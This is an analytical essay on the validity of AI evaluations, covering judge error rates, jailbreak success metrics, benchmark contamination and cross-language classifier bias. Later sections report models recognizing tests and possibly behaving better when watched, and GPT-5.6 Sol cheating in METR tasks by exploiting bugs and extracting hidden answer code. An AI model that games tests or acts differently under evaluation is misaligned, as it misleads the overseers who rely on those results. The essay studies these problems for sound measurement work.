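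They have since replaced some of the instruments. Between 901 K and 1,235 K, the 1968 scale relied on a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the voltage between two metals. In that range, the 1990 scale uses the platinum thermometer, which is much more precise. An operationalist could describe this as swapping a vague concept for a sharper one, but would then find it hard to explain why anyone should wait for better data about thermodynamic temperature before settling on a scale.

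### Two traits and two methods

Psychologists rarely have fixed points. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check that doesn't need them, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* (Maul, 2013) explains the reasoning behind it. If a trait is real and stable, different methods of measuring it should give consistent results (convergent validity). If two traits are distinct, measuring both with the same method should not make them look more closely related than they are (discriminant validity). To check both, researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

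Suppose trained annotators and a classifier each score the same 500 outputs of a language model, once for demeaning text and once for negative tone. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The figures in parentheses show how closely each procedure's scores match when the evaluators repeat it.

| | Demeaning, annotators | Negative, annotators | Demeaning, classifier | Negative, classifier |
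|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning, annotators | (0.90) | | | |
| Negative, annotators | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| Demeaning, classifier | 0.40 | 0.55 | (0.95) | |
| Negative, classifier | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | (0.94) |

The annotators' and the classifier's scores correlate fairly well for negative tone (0.70) but much less for demeaning text (0.40). The classifier's scores for demeaning text correlate more strongly with the annotators' scores for negative tone (0.55), and more strongly still with its own scores for negative tone (0.75), so they seem to measure mostly negative tone. The classifier is also more reliable than the annotators, at 0.95, but this only means that it makes the same mistake consistently. If the evaluators had measured demeaning text alone, they might have taken the correlation of 0.40 as modest evidence that the two procedures measure the same quantity.

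Correlations can also overstate how well two procedures agree. If a classifier always found half as many demeaning patterns as the annotators, the correlation would be 1, but a system scored by the classifier would look twice as safe as an identical system scored by the annotators. Maul similarly points out that psychologists usually define method effects as extra variation in scores that comes from the method, which leaves out any bias that shifts all the scores equally. Bridgman's condition was stricter because it required the numbers themselves to agree. Evaluators need this kind of agreement if they use annotators for one system and a classifier for another.

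The methods also need different flaws. Maul gives the example of measuring how well an employee resolves conflicts by asking the employee, the employee's peers and a supervisor. Each may be biased, but ideally not in the same way. A classifier trained on the annotators' labels would be a poor second method, because it could learn to make the same mistakes.

The matrix does not refute Bridgman by itself. Maul notes that researchers who speak of a method effect assume that some features of a method are incidental and that they could have measured the same attribute in another way. This assumption isn't always obviously true. A good set of correlations is evidence for it, since that is what we would expect if it were true, but a determined operationalist could still say that two different concepts happen to be correlated.

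### Concepts without fixed points

Astronomers cannot check the distance to a star with a ruler, but evaluators of AI systems can give the same 500 outputs to annotators and to a classifier and compare the two procedures over the whole range. The condition from Wallach and colleagues still applies, so a disagreement shows that a procedure is faulty only if both procedures share a systematized concept. If the annotators count slurs as demeaning and the classifier's developers left slurs out of their definition, retraining the annotators would waste money, because the disagreement comes from the definitions.

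The circularity problem also comes back. Wallach and colleagues describe convergent validity as agreement with already validated procedures, but the first procedure had no validated one to agree with. Evaluators can partly address this by using other kinds of evidence. If they know that demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints, their scores should correlate with complaints. If demeaning replies often follow queries that mention certain groups, the scores for the replies should help to predict which queries mentioned them. Like Daniell's silver crucibles, these checks are rough but don't require a second, trusted procedure. They are less conclusive than his because a failed prediction may be due to a problem with either the definition or the procedure.

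The comparison with physics is weakest for reference materials. Pure silver freezes at the same temperature everywhere, so two laboratories can both calibrate against it without exchanging instruments. There is no standard sample of toxicity or reasoning. Evaluators could write 100 outputs containing known numbers of demeaning patterns and test their classifier on those. This would be worth doing, but the numbers would depend on the evaluators' own definition of a demeaning pattern, and people who reject that definition would have no reason to accept the sample.

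Some AI concepts are easier to measure. Wallach and colleagues discuss systems that repeat pieces of their training data, and ask whether a copied passage must be at least 30 or 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long to count. Once evaluators have chosen a length and defined a match, a program can compare the outputs with the training data if the developers make it available.

For most other concepts, researchers also lack anything like the law of thermal expansion. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* uses the history of thermometry to argue that psychology has progressed slowly partly because psychologists have not faced the coordination problem. To infer what they cannot observe from what they can, they need to specify how the two are related. Evaluators who infer reasoning ability from the share of correct answers have the same problem.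 They may know that a better reasoner should usually score higher, but not how much higher.

Repeated correction also may not settle the matter, as it did for temperature. Tal doubts that it can for questionnaires about well-being, citing the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's argument that their validity depends partly on ethical considerations that vary with context. The same is probably true of demeaning text, since disagreement about what threatens someone's dignity is not an error that a better instrument would correct. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, are too varied to put on a single scale without losing meaning, and that researchers should use several measures instead.

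Physicists also face vague definitions, and their error estimates include what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls definitional uncertainty, the part that comes from vagueness about what they are measuring. It is tiny for the freezing point of pure silver, but for reasoning it could easily exceed all the other errors combined. Evaluators have to reduce it by making the definition more specific, because improving the test won't help.

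## Is it enough to give every system the same test?

Evaluators of AI systems have no fixed reference like the freezing point of silver, so they usually try to make results comparable by giving every system the same questions, settings and judge. This has advantages, but it can also fail, and a few kinds of failure account for most of the documented problems.

### What standard tests are good for

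Once someone has written the questions and scoring program for a standard test, giving it to another system takes little more than computing time. Nine countries and the European Union recommend automated tests to outside evaluators partly for this reason, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

Other people can also repeat a standard test, which helps them catch mistakes. Companies that host a model sometimes run it in a degraded form, for instance because of a software bug or a memory-saving shortcut, and an evaluator may not notice this from the score. The network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. This comparison only works if the evaluator and the developer used the same test.

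A standard test is also harder to tailor to a favored system. Each of Li and Ni's two small language models scored higher than the other under one prompt format, so an evaluator who preferred either model could have picked the format that favored it. Even an honest evaluator can get a misleading result by trying many procedures and keeping the best score. Suppose someone tests a system with ten equally good, unbiased procedures, and chance moves each score up or down by about 2 percentage points. The best score will be about 3 points too high on average.

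Fixing the procedure in advance prevents this, but the procedure doesn't have to be the same for every system. Evaluators can preregister their plans, which means writing them down and having others approve them before testing starts. A preregistered plan could include one list of toxic expressions for English and another for French.

Research on jailbreaking badly needed standards because every team used its own requests, settings and judges. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench and Chao and colleagues published JailbreakBench, two benchmarks meant to make the results comparable. HarmBench fixed details such as how much text each system could produce. JailbreakBench also distinguished tests by how much the attacker knows about the system. The attacker's knowledge is part of the estimand, so JailbreakBench standardized some of the definition as well as the procedure.

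### When shared errors cancel

The best argument for using one judge is that its errors may cancel. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a system responds harmfully at a true rate $\alpha$, the judge correctly flags a share $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ of all its responses and wrongly flags a further $\text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$. The score to expect is therefore

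$$\mathbb{E}[A] = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 for two systems whose true rates are 0.2 and 0.4. The first system scores $0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26$ and the second scores $0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42$. The scores are in the right order, but both are too high, and the gap between them is 16 points instead of 20.

Subtracting one expected score from the other shows why:

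$$\mathbb{E}[A_1] - \mathbb{E}[A_2] = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2).$$

As long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the factor $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ is positive and the order stays the same. An evaluator who only wants to know which system is safer doesn't need to know the judge's error rates, provided they are the same for both systems.

Ratios between scores are less reliable than rankings, especially when the behavior is rare. With the same judge, true rates of 1% and 2% produce scores of 10.8% and 11.6%. The second system misbehaves twice as often as the first, but its score is only about 7% higher, and most of the flagged responses from both systems are false alarms.

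### When the same judge makes different mistakes

All this assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. Two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. One system is nevertheless expected to score 0.46 and the other 0.60. With 1,000 responses from each system, the numbers work out like this:

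| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 80 | 150 |
| Mistakes in total | 200 | 200 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system. On system A it mostly misses harmful responses, which makes the score too low, while on system B it mostly flags harmless ones, which makes the score too high. Checking that the judge is equally accurate for both systems would not reveal the problem, and neither would a larger test.

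Unequal errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose system B is safer, with a true rate of 20% against 40% for system A, and the error rates stay as they are in the table. System B would then score 42% and system A 40%.

There is some evidence that judges make different mistakes on different systems. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whom Chouldechova and colleagues cite, noticed that both of their judges often mistook the language model Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another study, a judge flagged replies that contained only an end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out. Language models that serve as judges may also favor their own writing. These reports show that a judge's error rates can differ between systems, but not how much they usually differ, because studies of jailbreaking rarely report them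 separately for each system.

HarmBench's rule about the length of responses may have addressed only one effect of the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues had found that attacks seemed to succeed less often when systems produced longer responses, so they recommended setting the same response length for every system. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that length itself reduces harm, because adding text to a response whose first half is harmful can't normally make it harmless. They think the judge may make more mistakes on longer text. If so, fixing the length would make one source of error more equal across systems, but the judge could still react differently to each system's style, so they conclude that a standard setup isn't enough.

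### Two judges, two rankings

A standard test also requires choosing one judge, and that choice can determine which system does best. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used two judges in a safety test of two models from the AI company Anthropic. One judge followed fixed rules and the other was a version of ChatGPT. The figures are the share of harmful requests for which each judge decided that the model had complied.

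| | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based judge | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT as judge | 64% | 36% |

Claude Haiku looks safer according to the rules and much less safe according to ChatGPT. The formula for the gap implies that the two judges would be expected to rank the models the same way if they applied the same definition of harm, did better than chance, and each had equal error rates for the two models. So unless chance explains one of the gaps, either the judges applied different definitions or at least one of them had different error rates for the two models.

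Chouldechova and colleagues take the reversal as a sign of invalid measurement. It's hard to say which judge was wrong, because papers on jailbreaking seldom define success precisely enough to check a judge against the definition. If all the laboratories had agreed to use only the rule-based judge, they would all have reported that Claude Haiku was safer, but they would have had no more evidence than before that the ranking was right.

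### Questions that miss their target

The questions in a standard test can also be flawed. Chu and colleagues compared the safety of eight language models using 160 supposedly harmful requests based on the usage policies of major AI companies. The models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests even without any attempt to disguise them. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that complying with one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate the policy of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They considered seven borderline and two clearly harmless.

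The innocent requests can change the models' ranking even though every model received the same requests. Suppose half the requests in a test are innocent, and two models each refuse 90% of the truly harmful ones. If the first model answers all the innocent requests and the second refuses half of them, the first appears to comply with 55% of "harmful" requests and the second with 30%. The second model gets the better score only because it refuses innocent requests.

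Several of the political requests were also flawed because they asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material. A "yes" counted as a violation even if the model wrote nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues say that such answers are at best a proxy for what a model would do.

The same problem arises when researchers give language models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A person who agrees with "I pay attention to details" is describing their own habits, and psychologists can check the answer against what friends say or how the person works. A language model may agree because people often describe themselves this way in its training data. If two models took the same questionnaire under identical conditions and got different scores for conscientiousness, researchers couldn't conclude from the scores that one works more carefully. They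 would have to check whether the model with the higher score makes fewer careless errors, because evidence that the questionnaire works for people doesn't show that it works for language models.

### Public tests wear out

The contaminated benchmark in the paper by Chouldechova and colleagues was hypothetical, but a real one soon followed. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software tasks whose leaderboard Huang studied, consists of old problems from 12 public programming projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. It must write its own fix, which counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported two faults in the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and stopped publishing scores on it.

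One fault was in the hidden tests. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description, so a model that fixed the problem correctly using another name would fail. In other tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

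That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, before counting any flaws in the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% doesn't apply to those tasks, which OpenAI didn't audit because models usually solved them. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tasks and failed all the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The other fault was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered, while another model judged how much new information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so they must have seen those tasks in training.

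The two faults make each other worse. A model that remembers the original fix can use the right function name even though the description doesn't mention it, while an equally skilled model without this memory fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced this option. Suppose two models are equally good at programming, but one remembers enough to pass half of the 82 flawed tasks and the other passes none. The first will score 8 points higher, far more than the gap between many neighboring models on the leaderboard.

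OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. It has strong evidence that contamination happened but weaker evidence of how much it matters, because it didn't estimate how many points each model had gained. All three models remembered some tasks, so part of the advantage may cancel out when people compare their scores. The research organization Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

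Replacing a worn-out test isn't easy either. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

One solution is to keep the questions secret. NIST (2026) published plans for a program in which volunteers submit AI models for testing on data that the developers haven't seen, with common metrics and scoring. Secrecy should limit contamination, but it makes other faults harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI's engineers found the missing function name because they could read the hidden tests and compare them with the description.

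### One classifier, several languages

In the Canadian example, an English list of expressions missed most toxic responses in French. Evaluators might hope to avoid this by using a single classifier that covers many languages, such as Google's widely used Perspective API. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that readers would find the text toxic. The definition of "toxic" is the same in every language: rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion.

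Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, tested whether the classifier scores German text fairly. They collected 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English and scored both versions. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a moderator who removed everything scoring above the recommended threshold of 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English.

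To check whether the translation program had softened the insults, the researchers translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, so that both versions were translations. The results were similar. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, although encyclopedia articles are unlikely to contain abuse. The distribution of scores also suggested a fault in the classifier. A handful of exact values made up more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, whereas the scores from other countries were spread out smoothly.

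The study also found a strong correlation (0.9) between a tweet's German score and the difference between its German and English scores. This is partly to be expected, because the German score is part of the difference. If every English score were close to zero, the correlation would automatically be close to 1.

German may not be the only language affected. *From One to Many* (2024) describes a small test in which researchers translated 50 clearly hateful sentences into several languages. Thirty-four of the sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English, and average scores were higher in both German and Portuguese than in English. Nogara and colleagues mention an earlier study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, which used the same classifier and found German and Portuguese messages more toxic than English ones. Those messages may really have been more toxic, but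 the classifier could have produced the same pattern even if they weren't.

A classifier can also react to wording within a single language. Nogara and colleagues cite research in which changing a sentence from active to passive voice, or reordering its words, significantly changed its Perspective score. If one AI system writes more formally than another, the classifier could have different error rates for the two even if both write only in English.

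Changes over time cause a similar problem. A company can update a classifier without changing its name, so evaluators who follow the same instructions a year later may be using a different classifier. Suppose 5% of a system's responses are toxic in both years, and the classifier's TPR stays at 0.9. If an update cuts its FPR from 0.10 to 0.05, the measured rate drops from 14% to about 9%. The system appears to have become safer, although only the classifier has changed. The evaluators could detect this by saving the old responses and scoring them again with the new classifier.

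Nogara and colleagues scored their first set of tweets in 2022 and the others in 2023, which could make their results from different years differ. This doesn't affect their main comparison, because they scored the German tweets and the English translations in the same period.

### Models that recognize a test

People often behave better when they know someone is watching, and a language model may too. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this awareness can bias a score in either direction. A model might behave well because it can tell it is being tested, or badly because it can tell that its simulated actions have no real consequences.

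This matters for standard tests because some models recognize tests more often than others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5, released in 2025, identified 12.5% of the tests, and Opus 4.6, released in 2026, identified 45.5%.

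Suppose both versions misbehave in 10% of real interactions but never when they recognize a test. Opus 4.5 would then misbehave in 8.8% of tests and Opus 4.6 in only 5.5%. The newer version would look much safer, even though users would notice no difference. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that recognizing a test always prevents misbehavior. It also assumes that a model that can identify a test afterward recognized it at the time. A model that called everything a test would identify every test, so evaluators also need to know how often each model mistakes real use for a test.

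Counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test is not enough to measure its awareness of tests. Between the two versions, the share of interactions in which the model spontaneously said this fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, while its ability to identify tests rose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers and found that all six internally represented tests differently from real use, though this doesn't mean they acted on the difference.

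The evidence on whether models act on their awareness of being tested is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In other studies, researchers changed how aware a model was of being tested and then looked at its behavior. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), for example, found that this shifted safety-related behavior, but the size and even the direction of the shift varied from model to model. If this is right, a standard test could make one model look safer than it is and another look more dangerous, and the two biases would add up when the models are compared.

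Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Opus 4.6. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company says that suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, such as cooperating with misuse, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, in which case the ordinary test results are too favorable. Or wondering whether a request is a test may help the model recognize misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users and the ordinary results would be about right.

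Results from more recent models haven't settled the question. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8's awareness of being tested seemed to have only modest effects on its behavior. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model showed significant awareness and didn't always express it. At least one outside evaluator has refused to give an opinion on a model's safety because the model seemed to recognize the tests.

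### What official guidance recommends

Governments have begun to publish advice on these problems, most of it still in draft. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on a guide to automated benchmarks. In the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge" and that such benchmarks can't meet every goal of an evaluation. In August, NIST published another draft, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which helps organizations design assessments to fit their own needs. The standards body ANSI presented it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests" in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Within a few weeks, NIST had announced both a program of common tests and a framework for customized ones. The two are compatible because they serve different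 needs. A developer needs a common test to learn how its model ranks, but a hospital may not need one to learn whether a model suits its patients.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most detailed advice on judges. It says that the prompts and settings used to produce responses may differ between systems, depending on the purpose of the test, but that evaluators should *always* score the responses with the same criteria and graders, so that they compare the responses and not differences in how they were judged.

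The two systems that scored 46% and 60% show why this reason isn't good enough. The same grader applied the same criteria to both, and the whole difference in their scores came from how it judged them. Using the same criteria is sound because it keeps the definition constant. Using the same grader is also a sensible default, but it makes the comparison fair only if the grader makes similar mistakes on both systems.

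The network also advises evaluators to compare an automated judge's decisions with human judgments on a representative sample, and to check the judge for bias. This check can miss large errors if the sample pools responses from different systems. Across all 2,000 responses in the example, the judge would be 80% accurate and would flag 53% as harmful, when 50% were. That 3-point difference is the average of two larger errors, because one system's score is 4 points too low and the other's is 10 points too high. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system. Evaluators can also use this information to correct the scores for the judge's errors.

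Separate checks take a lot of work. To estimate a TPR of about 0.9 to within 5 points, evaluators need roughly 140 harmful responses. If only 2% of a system's responses are harmful, they would have to read about 7,000 responses to find that many, and then do the same for every other system in the comparison. They can't save time by reading only the responses that the judge flagged, because they would never see the harmful ones it missed.

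## When does one name cover two different quantities?

Scores with the same name often estimate different quantities. One test may give a system more attempts than another, or count as a success what the other counts as a failure. Two benchmarks for "bias" may define bias differently. Evaluators can correct a score for a judge's errors once they know how often the judge makes them, but even perfect judges and unlimited data would not make such scores comparable.

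### One success in 392 attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, A and B. Researchers tried both on the same language model with the same judge. Method A had an attack success rate of 0.89 and method B had 0.31, so the researchers concluded that A was more effective.

For method B, the model gave one response to each request and the judge decided whether it was harmful. For method A, the model gave 392 responses to each request, a program picked the one that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the program to pick the response lowered the score only modestly, so A's score is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful.

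Suppose each response to a request has the same chance $p$ of being harmful, regardless of the other responses. One response is harmless with probability $1-p$, so $K$ responses are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If $p$ is 0.01 and $K$ is 392, the chance of at least one harmful response, and so of success under A's rule, is about 0.98. Under B's rule, the same request would succeed 1% of the time. Even if $p$ is only 0.001, A's rule gives 0.32, slightly more than B's overall score.

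More attempts can raise this kind of score but can't lower it. A's score for a single response is therefore at most 0.89, and B's score for 392 responses is at least 0.31, so either method could score higher if both had the same number of attempts. The comparison would have been informative if B had scored higher with one response than A did with 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that scoring 392 of B's intermediate attempts would be fairer, and B had produced enough of them to do this.

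Some of the success credited to a jailbreaking method may come from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study to a language model 50 times without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in Chu and colleagues' study scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts per request. The two figures come from different judges, so the 5-point gap means little. Many of the requests were innocent, so the 83% doesn't show that the model was dangerous. But researchers who report this kind of score for a new method should at least show that it works better than repeating the original request.

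### What an average leaves out

Some requests are more likely than others to produce a harmful response. If $p_P$ is the chance that a single response to request $P$ is harmful, the estimands for one attempt and for $K$ attempts are

$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{E}[p_P] \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha_K = \mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p_P)^K\big],$$

where the averages run over all requests. Two systems can have the same $\alpha_1$ and very different values of $\alpha_K$, as in this invented example:

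| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | Always on 20% of requests, never on the rest | 20% of the time on every request |
| Score with one attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Score with 50 attempts | 20% | Over 99.99% |

Asking the first system again never changes the outcome, while the second system eventually fails on almost everything. Knowing that both systems score 20% with one attempt isn't enough to work out what they would score with 50. That calculation requires the chance of failure for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison often can't be repaired afterward unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

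The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the first system always fails on 30% of requests and never on the rest, and the second fails 10% of the time on every request. With one attempt per request, the second system looks safer because it fails 10% of the time and the first fails 30% of the time. The second system's chance of failing at least once rises to 27% with three attempts and 34% with four, while the first system's stays at 30%, so the first looks safer with four attempts.

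Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with method A, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 system settings. Under most settings, about 20% of single responses were harmful. The share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 varied much more between settings. Some settings gave more requests a small chance of producing a harmful response instead of practically none, but lowered the chance for many others. The average hardly changed, but small chances add up over 49 attempts. The original study's claim that some settings made models more vulnerable was mostly untrue for single responses.

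Which score to use depends on the purpose. The score for many attempts is more relevant to a persistent attacker who can recognize a success, and the score for one attempt is more relevant to someone who asks once. The same choice comes up when measuring useful abilities. Suppose a coding system completes a type of job 90% of the time. A programmer who can test each attempt and keep the best of ten will almost always get a working program. If a company leaves the system to do ten such jobs unattended, the system will complete all ten only 35% of the time.

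Chouldechova and colleagues found two jailbreaking papers that use "Top-1" for different quantities. Suppose researchers try two ways of wording ten requests. The first works for five of the requests and the second works for the other five. One paper counts a request as a success if either wording works, which would give 100%. The other calculates a success rate for each wording and reports the higher one, which would give 50%. In some papers but not others, researchers also choose the best wording using the same requests they report results on, which makes that wording look more successful than it would on new requests. Many papers don't make these details clear, and the published code often omits the calculation.

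### Three results from the same runs

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had trouble deciding this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. METR reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model completes about half of the tasks. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person.

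GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness (the software around the model). Its estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on what it did with these attempts:

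| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The three rules correspond to different questions. Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model completes within the rules when left to its own inclinations. Counting it as success measures how long a task the model can pass by any means, including finding a flaw in the test. An evaluator who leaves out the cheating attempts may want to know what the model could do if it didn't cheat, but the remaining attempts are poor evidence of this. The model may have cheated mainly on the tasks it found hardest, and excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

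METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the two larger estimates are far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. The runs were the same under each rule, so the choice of rule explains the jump from 11.3 to over 270 hours, but the true horizons under the three rules could be much closer together or further apart. METR concluded from other evidence, including scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of other leading models.

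Using one rule for every model makes the estimands match, but the result may still not answer the reader's question. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the 11.3 hours as roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6. That is a fair comparison of how the two models behave in the test, but a weaker one of what they can do, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly.

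Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and fails the other 40, without cheating. Another solves 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. The first model scores 60%, while the second scores 50% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If evaluators exclude the 30 tasks where the second model cheated, it scores 50 out of 70, or 71%, and still beats the first. Without cheating, the second model could have solved anywhere from 50 to 80 tasks, so these results can't show which model is more capable. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so rerunning the disputed tasks with clearer instructions might tell evaluators more than choosing a scoring rule afterward.

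### Benchmarks that share a label

Evaluators can easily specify how many attempts a system gets or whether cheating counts, but they find it harder to define stereotyping or reasoning. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for example, left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype. If more crowdworkers on one benchmark than on the other counted such generalizations as stereotypes, the two benchmarks would measure different quantities, even though both call what they measure "stereotyping".

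Mathematics benchmarks also have different aims. Wallach and colleagues point out that MATH's creators wanted to measure "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's were interested in what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Some benchmarks score only the final answer, while others score each step of the reasoning or check for unnecessary steps. A model that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out would succeed on a benchmark that scores only the answer but fail on one that scores each step.

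Even when a benchmark's questions are clearly described, it may be unclear which ability they measure. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems whose creators say it tests informal reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. The creators gave their own model a calculator, and if other evaluators don't, their scores will depend partly on arithmetic. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but that people should be clearer when they use it to make claims about logical reasoning.

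If several benchmarks measure the same ability, their scores should agree to some extent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of benchmarks for mathematical reasoning, such as MATH and FrontierMath. Benchmark creators often don't check for this agreement. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 35.2% of articles compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities.

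Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label, such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal". They then dropped four benchmarks on which the top models scored about the same as the typical one, and four that had problems with the format of answers. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the correlation between the two benchmarks' rankings of the models. A negative correlation means that the two benchmarks tend to rank the models in opposite orders.

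Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly ranked the models in similar ways. But benchmarks for different abilities often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same one, so the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" may not refer to separate quantities. Safety benchmarks agreed much less. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative, so two bias benchmarks could easily give opposite answers about which of two models was less biased.

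A weak correlation doesn't prove that either benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate. Two sound benchmarks could likewise measure different aspects of bias, in which case evaluators shouldn't compare scores on one with scores on the other. Strong correlations are also ambiguous. A more capable model may do better on nearly every benchmark, and the study didn't adjust for this, so reasoning and knowledge could be different abilities that usually improve together.

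The format of a benchmark mattered too. Desai and colleagues looked at benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and tried to predict how closely each pair would agree. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice, was about twice as strong a predictor as sharing a label. When the researchers classified format only by whether a benchmark used a language model as judge, sharing a label no longer predicted closer agreement. Similarly, a gender bias test agreed more closely with the race version of the same benchmark than with gender bias tests from other benchmarks.

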